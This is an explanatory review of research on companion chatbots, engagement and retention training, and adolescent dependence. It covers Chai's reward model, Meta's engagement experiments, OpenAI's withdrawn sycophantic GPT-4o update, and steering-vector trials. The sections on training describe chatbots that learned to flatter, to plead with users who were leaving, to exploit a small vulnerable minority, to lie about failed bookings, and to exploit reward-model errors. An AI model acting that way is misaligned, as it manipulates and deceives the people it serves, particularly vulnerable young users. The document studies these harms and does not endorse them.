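# Do companion chatbots built to retain users foster dependence in adolescents? The evidence

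## Companion chatbots, retention and dependence

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people talk to mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Character.AI, Replika and Chai are among the best known. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a conversation, but the user talks to a named character with its own temperament rather than to an assistant. Many adolescents (people aged about 10 to 19) use these products. Critics say that the companies tune them to keep users coming back, and that this makes some young users dependent.

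ChatGPT, by contrast, is a general-purpose chatbot, though some people use it for company. Whether a chatbot serves as a companion depends on the user as well as the design. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a psychiatric review, recounts the case of a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who gave ChatGPT the looks and personality of an idol he admired. He ended up with five virtual lovers and about two hours of role-play a day, and his sleep and work suffered. This kind of shift may be common. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 studies, cites evidence that people who start with practical tasks can slide into emotional engagement without noticing. Still, findings about ChatGPT do not automatically apply to a product sold for companionship.

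### What sustains the bond, and what it earns

A companion chatbot has a persona with a stable name, backstory and way of speaking. Many also have a memory, so they can bring up details from earlier conversations. In role-play, the user and the chatbot write a story together, which need never end. The chatbot is available at any hour, and notifications bring the user back to it. Dagnino and colleagues single out constant availability and non-judgmental, frictionless replies as features that foster attachment. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, cite earlier design research that also points to notifications, agreeable replies and the slight unpredictability of each answer. Vasiliu also mentions daily streaks and regular prompts, which are familiar from games.

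Some of what keeps users engaged is how the chatbot behaves. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. Relationship-seeking means acting as if it wanted a personal bond, by claiming feelings, disclosing things about itself and showing interest in the user. Emotional manipulation goes further and uses guilt, neediness or fear of missing out to change what a person does, often as they are leaving. The surrounding app can do this too. Shen and colleagues quote the dialogue Character.AI used in 2025 to warn users who wanted to delete their accounts that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared".

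When Replika removed a single feature, erotic role-play, users on a Reddit forum responded with grief and anger, which Vasiliu likens to withdrawal. The comparison is suggestive but loose, since people who post about a loss are self-selected and people also mourn things they never depended on.

Businesses mainly track two measures, engagement and retention. Engagement is how much people use a product, for example the messages they send or the minutes they spend. Retention is the share of new users who are still using it after a set time, often 30 days. If 1,000 people install an app and 150 still open it 30 days later, its 30-day retention is 15%. An app can keep a few users engaged for hours and still have low retention because everyone else leaves within a week. Drawing on earlier research, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion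 Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* that designers in much of the technology industry treat time or activity as a sign of success.

How much a company gains from retaining users or lengthening their sessions depends on how it charges. Character.AI's subscription costs $9.99 a month and buys faster replies and voice calls, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Subscribers pay the same amount however many messages they send, while the company pays for the computing power each message uses, so a subscription business needs people to stay but has little reason to lengthen their sessions. Income from ads, by contrast, grows with usage, as Liftoff's *Character.AI optimizes ad monetization across 1+ hour of daily user engagement*, a promotional case study by an advertising vendor, states. Character.AI introduced in-app advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early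 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which summarizes press reports of a court declaration by the company's chief executive. These changes gave the company more commercial reason to lengthen sessions, but they do not show whether it trained its chatbots to do so.

### Character.AI

Character.AI comes up more than any other product in the debate about adolescents. Users made most of its characters. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company in November 2021 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). By March 2023 investors valued it at more than a billion dollars, although it had no revenue. In 2024 both founders returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

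Character.AI both appealed to young people and admitted them. Replika and Nomi officially admit only adults, but Character.AI's terms accepted users from the age of 13 (16 in the European Union), as Namvarpour and colleagues point out. In November 2025 the company began to restrict open-ended chat for users under 18. State attorneys general claim that minors hold 2.1 million of its more than 21 million American accounts, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). If that count relies on the ages users gave, it leaves out children who claimed to be adults.

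Character.ai was popular but not profitable. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. On October 12, 2026, it filed for Chapter 11, the American bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets under court supervision. The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), attributes the filing to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds"; families of adolescents who died or harmed themselves had sued it. According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), the filings describe a business that could not have lasted even without the legal costs. The failure does not mean that nobody can earn money this way. *An AI Storytelling Startup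 is On Pace to Generate $100 Million* (Osawa) reports that the Korean company Wrtn takes in more than $8 million a month from AI storytelling apps.

Character.AI is still running. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, and the court plans to hear the matter on December 7 and 8, 2026. Much of the research on adolescents and companions describes a version of Character.AI that minors can no longer use in the same way.

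### Heavy use, attachment, dependence and harm

Public discussion often fails to distinguish between heavy use, attachment, emotional dependence and problematic use. Heavy use refers to quantity, such as hours a day. Attachment means that the user feels close to the chatbot and would miss it. Emotional dependence is reliance on the chatbot for emotional needs, with distress when it is unavailable and difficulty cutting down. Problematic use is use that a person struggles to control and that harms sleep, school, relationships or health. A girl who spends two hours every evening writing a fantasy saga with a character, but still sleeps well and sees her friends, is a heavy user and perhaps attached. A boy who chats for only twenty minutes a day may be dependent if he cannot face school without it.

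Researchers do not agree on what these terms mean. Vasiliu's review arranges them as a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top. This order fits poorly with the review's own definitions, in which problematic use involves impairment or distress but dependence, supposedly more severe, need not involve clear impairment. Dagnino and colleagues offer a more workable test. They consider use problematic when it brings real impairment, loss of control or distress, not simply when it involves habit or attachment.

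Most studies of chatbot "addiction" use the psychologist Mark Griffiths's model of behavioural addiction, which has six components. The table gives Shen and colleagues' summary of each component, with an invented example.

| Component | Meaning | Example with a companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | A student plans the next scene of a role-play through every lesson |
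| Mood modification | The person uses the activity to change how they feel | After a quarrel at home, a boy opens the app to calm down |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Half an hour of chat before bed was once enough, and now it takes three |
| Withdrawal | Bad feelings follow when the activity stops or shrinks | A server outage leaves a girl anxious and irritable |
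| Conflict | The activity interferes with the rest of life | Late-night chats cost a student sleep, and grades fall |
| Relapse | Attempts to cut down fail | A user deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Tuesday |

*Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, uses similar definitions, and Namvarpour and colleagues applied all six components to posts by self-described 13- to 17-year-olds. Conflict and repeated failure to stop are much stronger signs of harm than salience and mood modification, which would also describe a teenager absorbed in a series of novels.

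Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, includes a diagnosis of chatbot addiction. Both recognize gambling disorder, Vasiliu explains. ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, whereas DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more study. A chatbot diagnosis might have criteria like those for gaming disorder in ICD-11: impaired control, growing priority over other interests and continuation despite harm, typically over twelve months. Some critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful concept because few studies have shown that users suffer real impairment. Shen and colleagues respond that over-diagnosis and leaving real problems unnamed are both dangers.

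The questionnaires are a bigger weakness than the vocabulary. Dagnino and colleagues traced the scales in their 37 studies and found that researchers had adapted many of them from measures of social media, smartphone or computer addiction. One study took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Adapting these scales assumes that problems with chatbots resemble problems with gambling or gaming, and that assumption needs testing. Unlike a slot machine, a chatbot can adjust to the user's mood and appear to understand it. Items about tolerance and withdrawal may also miss the outcome that worries many parents most, a growing preference for the chatbot over other people.

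Many scales also combine items that measure different things. One that Dagnino and colleagues examined includes "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and a statement about always preferring ChatGPT for finding information. The first concerns control, the second concerns attachment and the third may reflect only convenience, yet all three count toward a single score. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) also caution that such measures may confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance.

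Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% counted as dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. According to Dagnino and colleagues, the study's scale came from smartphone addiction measures. Its questions were about AI in general rather than companions.

*Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a 2026 review, describes several newer and better instruments that score emotional and functional reliance separately. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, instead took questions about craving from a scale of dependence on other people and replaced the partner with AI. This method keeps homework help out of the score, but it relies on the assumption that longing for a chatbot resembles longing for a person.

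### Four steps from retention to harm

The charge against companion chatbots combines four claims, and each could be true or false on its own:

1. Companies optimize the products for retention or engagement.
2. This optimization changes how the chatbot behaves, for instance towards flattery or pressure to stay.
3. The changed behaviour makes users more attached.
4. Adolescents then become dependent, and the dependence harms them.

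A company can raise retention without making users dependent, for example through faster replies and fewer crashes. Users can also grow attached to and dependent on a chatbot persona that nobody tuned for retention, for instance because it has a good memory. Changing the training target would do little to prevent that kind of dependence.

Evidence for the first claim has to come largely from the companies, through technical papers, statements to investors and internal documents disclosed in lawsuits. Evidence for the second can come from training experiments. Researchers may build a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies, and use the scores to train the chatbot or select its replies. They can then compare its behaviour with that of a chatbot without this treatment. Audits, in which outsiders test a released product, provide only partial evidence on the second claim, because the outsiders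 can observe a companion pleading with a user to stay but cannot establish why.

Testing the third claim requires trials that randomly assign people to chatbots that behave differently, because people who choose a clingy companion may already differ from those who don't. The fourth claim is the hardest to test. A survey at a single point in time cannot show whether a chatbot made an adolescent lonely or a lonely adolescent sought out a chatbot. Panel studies, which question the same people two or more times, can at least show which came first. Young people's own accounts and court cases describe in detail how dependence can develop in one person, but not how often it does. Research so far includes few experiments or panel studies. Of the 36 papers on AI dependence that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 19 were correlational studies of a single point in time, one followed people over time and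 one was an experiment.

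## What training for engagement does to a chatbot's behaviour

Chai Research, which makes the Chai app, is one of the few companion businesses to have published its method. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company picked replies that would keep people talking. They are open about the purpose, writing that businesses of this kind typically try to raise 30-day retention.

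### How Chai picked its replies

Retention is slow to measure. A test has to run for 30 days, and each user has to talk to the same version of the chatbot throughout. Irvine and colleagues therefore used a quicker stand-in, mean conversation length. If a sample contains m conversations, and the user sends n₁ messages in the first, n₂ in the second and so on, then

mean conversation length = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ) / m

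A few very long conversations can greatly raise the mean number of messages per conversation. On one day in October 2022, half of all Chai conversations ended within ten messages, but about one in a thousand ran past 5,000. The team therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes the mean stable but excludes the heaviest use, which a researcher interested in dependence would examine first.

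The team then needed to label millions of replies as engaging or not, without paying anyone to read them. They assumed that a user who keeps writing is interested, and that the last few replies before a user leaves have failed to hold them. In a conversation with n replies, the label y of reply number i is

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ n − K, and yᵢ = 0 if i > n − K

K is the number of further messages the user must send for a reply to count as engaging. (The paper's printed formula puts one reply in both groups; the version above follows the paper's written definition.) With K = 1, every reply that the user answers counts. K = 2 worked better in Chai's tests, and higher values did not improve results further.

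A reward model learned to predict these labels from the text. Its score for a reply is the estimated probability that the reply will turn out to be engaging:

R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1, given reply rᵢ and the conversation so far)

For each user message, the chatbot generated N candidate replies, normally four, and the app showed the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. This changed only which reply the user saw, not the chatbot itself, which was an open model called GPT-J that Chai had trained further on novels.

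An invented example illustrates the procedure. A girl chats with a character, which replies six times before she leaves, and K is 2.

| Reply | Messages she sends afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Replies 5 and 6 count as failures even if she left because dinner was ready.

Later another user types "goodbye, I have to sleep". The chatbot's candidate replies include "Good night, sleep well" and "You're leaving already? I'll be so lonely." In the stored chats, most users closed the app after a reply like the first, so the reward model scores it 0.10. After replies like the second, many users wrote an apology and then a second goodbye. Those two further messages gave the reply a label of 1, so this candidate scores 0.45 and the app shows it. Nobody wrote a rule telling the chatbot to make people feel guilty.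 The label records only that users wrote back, whether from pleasure or discomfort.

The rule is also biased against good endings, because a kind farewell that works as intended ends the conversation and so always gets a 0. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes guilt-laden farewells in real apps, but their presence does not show whether a reward of this kind produced them.

### What Chai's tests measured

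Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned live users to the chatbot with or without the reward model. They first compared conversation length over about twelve hours, then tested the more promising versions for 30-day retention with new users, in groups of at least 10,000. The abstract reports gains of up to 70% in conversation length and more than 30% in retention. The retention figure matches the detailed results, but there the largest gain in length from the reward model alone is 51%. The paper also has placeholders where some numbers should be, so the 70% figure deserves some caution.

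One test compared three things the reward model could predict. Chai users can press a button to regenerate a reply they dislike, and the team used these presses as a second source of labels.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
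| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 100 of 1,000 new users would have stayed without the reward model, a 30% gain means that 130 stayed. The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Avoiding replies that people rejected brought twice as many users back, though it hardly lengthened conversations. Much of Chai's gain in retention may therefore have come from fewer bad replies. Speed also mattered, as an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by about 3%.

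Irvine and colleagues measured only how much people used the chatbot. They took longer chats as a sign of enjoyment and did not measure loneliness, sleep, distress or difficulty stopping. They also did not report how the winning replies differed in content from the losing ones. The paper is strong evidence that one companion company optimized for retention, but it does not show how this affected the way the chatbot talked to users.

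### Meta's AI characters

Meta, a much larger company, has since published a similar account. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve two measures of engagement, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in a test week in which a person uses the product, so it rises when people open chats on more days. Depth is the average amount of use among people who use the product at all, so it rises when they chat for longer.

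Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. The team also tried signals from real users and kept two to help select training examples: a thumbs-up, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. The second signal is close to Chai's label with K = 1. Unlike Chai in 2023, Meta used its rewards to retrain the chatbot itself.

In week-long randomized tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The eighth, version 12, reduced depth by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's about 71% of the time on conversations from real users, an unusually high rate. Training had exploited errors in the reward model instead of making the chatbot more engaging, and the team afterwards treated very high rates as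 a warning.

If heavy training on a proxy can miss the company's own target, it can also miss the user's interests, and nobody may notice unless those interests are measured. Nie and colleagues screened conversations for safety violations and tracked qualities such as positive sentiment, needless refusals and "preachy" tone. None of the production metrics they list concerns dependence or wellbeing.

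### Rewarding laughter and hearts

Some experiments describe how a reward changes the way a chatbot talks. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) collected about 45,000 online exchanges between people and a variety of small chatbots, then trained new chatbots on them. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. It is "offline" when the model learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try things out on people. The researchers also penalized the chatbots for straying too far from ordinary language. Without this penalty, a chatbot rewarded for asking questions did little except ask questions.

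One reward was the user's laughter, which a program detected by looking for strings such as "ha" and "lol". Chatbots trained on it became "extremely supportive and cheerful" compared with the others. The researchers had not asked for this. They noticed it after training and then drew up lists of phrases to measure it. Their list of supportive phrases includes kind words ("you're not alone") and also expressions of agreement ("you're right" and "that's a good idea").

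This is weak early evidence that a harmless-looking reward can produce a flattering chatbot. The models were tiny by present standards, and the study reports the finding in one sentence of an appendix. The 80 raters who tried the chatbots did not score the laughter-trained one higher overall than a baseline without reward training. The study also found that replies users voted up did not come from longer conversations, although critics often treat user approval and conversation length as the same thing.

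Meta later tried something similar on a far larger scale. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI assistant would react to a reply with a heart. They combined this score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions that gave the heart score no weight, a small weight or a larger one. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

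The larger weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, from roughly 10 to 13 per 10,000 replies. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses closest to a companion app. The helpfulness score fell by 16%. Han and colleagues also found that the heart score tended to conflict with safety, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

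Training on hearts made this chatbot less likely to prolong conversations. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the more heavily trained one. In one conversation it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This happened because people often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, so training favoured closing lines. Chai's labels would discourage closing lines, because they mark the final reply in every conversation as a failure.

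### When some users reward harmful replies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when people approve of replies that are bad for them. For ethical and practical reasons, they had a second language model play the user and give the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the chatbot towards the approved replies and away from the disapproved ones. They repeated this until approval stopped rising.

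They built four settings in which approval and the user's interest could come apart.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems, as with a therapist | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
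| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A pleasant experience soon afterwards | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Questions about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, showed it as well.

Realistically, not everyone would reward bad advice in the therapy-like setting, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. Most approved of sound replies, while a minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, approved of harmful ones. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as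 long as some other cue correlated with approval of harmful replies. A companion that remembers months of conversation would have many such cues, although the experiment did not test such a companion.

Neither remedy the researchers tried worked reliably. Adding standard safety examples reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Before training, the researchers also used another model to remove conversations it classified as harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began nudging users away from booking, which is harder to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful chatbots often scored no differently from the original model, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

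The main weakness is that the experiment relies on a language model to simulate users' approval. Williams and colleagues also describe the advice setting as unrealistic. Their conversations were only one or two exchanges long because training over as many as ten steps proved unstable. The study therefore shows that ordinary training methods can produce a chatbot that identifies and exploits a vulnerable minority of users if their feedback rewards this, but not how often real users' feedback does.

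Meta's experiment with hearts is the closest later test with real people, and its results were milder. The chatbot's tone became bubblier and it said goodbye too often. Han and colleagues gave substantial weight to helpfulness and safety, which may explain the difference. But they looked for changes by reading sample replies and comparing averages across all users or broad types of use. Williams and colleagues found that such averages can miss harm confined to a small group.

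### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

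OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, reproduces part of OpenAI's first statement, in which the company attributed the error to too much focus on "short-term feedback".

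Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, so managers released it despite the testers' concerns.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that by that April, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and tested the best few on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager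 to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

Return visits can therefore shape a chatbot even if they are not part of any reward signal. The choice of HH resembles Chai's selection among four replies, except that the candidates were whole versions of a model. A company could truthfully say it does not train on retention and still release the version that retains users best.

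The case is better evidence than a simulation because the users and the product were real and the company had little reason to exaggerate its own mistake. But it was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI made several changes in the same update and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the version the company went back to was also too flattering, so the use of those ratings in the April update cannot be the whole explanation.

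Many users disliked the update as soon as it was released, which suggests that a short trial is a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot. Others became fond of GPT-4o in its various versions. When OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, Fortune (2026) reported, and some protested that its successor was cold.

### Whether people come back to a chatbot that flatters them

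Training on approval or return visits will favour flattery only if people reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models did so 49% more often than people. One set of 2,000 posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against every poster, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

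The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right (by about 25% in the live chats) and less willing to apologize or make amends (by about 10%). They still rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 13% higher.

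In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from agreement, giving some participants replies in a friendly, human-like style and others replies in a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no significant difference to how people judged the conflict or to their willingness to return, but endorsement did. The cheerful tone that training on heart reactions produced at Meta may therefore matter less than whether the chatbot takes the user's side.

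The "dependence" in the paper's title means trust and willingness to come back, not emotional dependence. The study measured people's stated intentions after a single encounter, not their later behaviour. The participants' average age was 38, and the models were general-purpose chatbots rather than companions. The study also compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may reflect people's dislike of a chatbot that tells them they are wrong. Even so, the experiments supply a step the argument needs by showing that people prefer replies that make their judgment worse and expect to return for more.

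### How far the training objective explains flattery

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, cited here as *Position* (2026), concludes that sycophancy is a predictable result of such training. It argues that if training labels reward affirmation, a model will not learn to distinguish comforting a person from endorsing what the person believes. Someone frightened by a strange idea needs reassurance but may instead be told that the idea is true. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, describes validation as how a product keeps users engaged. Some people in its focus groups recognized overt flattery and still felt drawn to it, so knowing about the tactic may not protect users from it.

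The argument is sound within limits, but it is easy to apply too broadly. It applies most directly to training for approval. Conversation length and retention are different targets and can favour different behaviour. For example, a guilt-inducing goodbye might keep a user talking for five more minutes tonight but lead him to delete the app next week. A reward for conversation length would favour that goodbye, while an accurate reward for 30-day retention would count against it.

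Few companies are likely to train on retention itself. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week, but warned that such long-term outcomes are much harder to predict from a single reply. A company that wants retention will therefore tend to train on a faster signal, such as hearts, ratings or the next message, and check retention afterwards. The side effects of training on that signal then enter the product, and the retention check will detect them only if they drive users away.

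Chatbots also flatter users when nobody has trained them for retention. Paid annotators may prefer agreeable answers even though they won't be returning to the product, and Williams and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on annotators' judgments may contribute to sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues also measured high rates of flattery in freely downloadable models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, which other companies can build into their own products. A companion chatbot built on one of these models may therefore flatter users even if its maker does no engagement training.

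*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found, using Reddit posts, that models become more sycophantic when a message contains emotional context. People often tell companion chatbots about their feelings, so this effect could be stronger there than in ordinary use. The paper also describes such a system as strategically adjusting its replies to sustain engagement, which is more than the finding supports. A model can react this way because its training text or its annotators favoured sympathy, even if nobody trained it to retain users.

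Companies' stated aims do not settle the matter. In papers meant for other engineers, Chai Research wrote about retention and Meta's team wrote about engagement breadth and depth. OpenAI's spokesperson, by contrast, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches whether users return because that shows the product is useful. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the goal as helping users explore ideas and make decisions. Yet in October 2025, after users had complained that a safer model felt colder, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Users may return because the product is useful or because they are dependent on it, and return rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

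Even this much information is missing for most companion products. Nie and colleagues call the development of conversational models "largely opaque". Chai's paper describes a 2023 system built on a model that is now obsolete, and the company may have changed its methods since. Lawsuits make allegations about Character.AI's design, but these don't establish how the company trained its models. The experiments show that training on users' reactions can produce flattery and, in simulation, manipulation. Whether it did so in a particular companion depends on which signals the company used, how much weight it gave them and what it checked before release.

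## Trials that assign adults to different chatbots

Training on users' reactions can make a chatbot more flattering. Trials that randomly assign users to different chatbots and follow them for some weeks can test whether such a chatbot makes people attached to it or harms their health. The main trials of this kind studied adults, so their results may not hold for adolescents.

### A dial for relationship-seeking

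In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot whose relationship-seeking they could increase or decrease. They counted humour and claims of lived experience as relationship-seeking.

The simplest way to make a chatbot warm or cold would be a written instruction, but users can undo it. The team simulated users who asked the chatbot, halfway through a conversation, to act like a close friend or like a tool. Chatbots with only a written instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while a chatbot controlled by a steering vector shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

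A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, its activations. Shifting these numbers in a particular direction can change a trait of the reply. If a is the list of activations at one layer, v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) is a number the researchers choose, the model continues its work from

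a′ = a + λv

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a = (0.2, −1.0, 0.7) and v = (0.4, 0.1, −0.2). With λ = 0.5, the new activations are (0.4, −0.95, 0.6). With λ = −0.5, they are (0.0, −1.05, 0.8). Changing the sign of λ reverses the shift in the reply, and increasing its size makes the shift stronger.

To find v, Kirk and colleagues had language models write about 16,000 examples. Each paired a relationship-seeking reply, T, with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message, O. Let Δ(T) and Δ(O) be the changes that steering causes in the logarithm of each reply's probability. Training adjusted v to minimize the average of

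−log σ(dβ[Δ(T) − Δ(O)])

Here d is randomly set to +1 or −1, which determines whether the training step adds or subtracts v. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β limits how much the steered model differs from the original. The expression shrinks if adding v favours T over O when d is +1, or if subtracting v favours O over T when d is −1. A single vector can therefore push the chatbot in both directions.

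The trials applied the vector to Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, at five strengths (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). At 0, the vector has no effect and the model behaves as usual. In an invented example, a user mentions a quarrel with her sister. At −1, the chatbot might reply that family conflict is common and list steps to take. At +1, it might reply that its heart sank when it read her message.

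In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. But the model's sycophancy score also rose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than the trials used. The trials therefore tested friendliness and agreement together and cannot show which mattered.

### Liking and wanting

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a topic (personal matters or British policy debates), and a chatbot that either could or could not draw on earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot in a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

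Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether liking, the pleasure an experience gives, would diverge from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but addiction researchers have found that people can want something without liking it much, as when a gambler feels driven to play a game that no longer gives much pleasure.

After every conversation, the team asked participants to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Most comparisons were between the two relationship-seeking doses and the two relationship-avoiding ones. In the first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because participants came to enjoy the relationship-seeking chatbots less and the relationship-avoiding ones more, at about the same rate. They rated the two kinds equally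 helpful.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher among those with relationship-seeking chatbots. It rose over the month in every group, and faster at higher doses. But most of the rise came in the final week, so it may partly be a reaction to the coming loss of daily access. Participants also felt less understood by the chatbot over the month, especially at higher doses.

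Relationship-seeking chatbots also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points. Talking about emotional topics instead of politics raised it by 7.5 points. Neither effect appeared a month after a single session.

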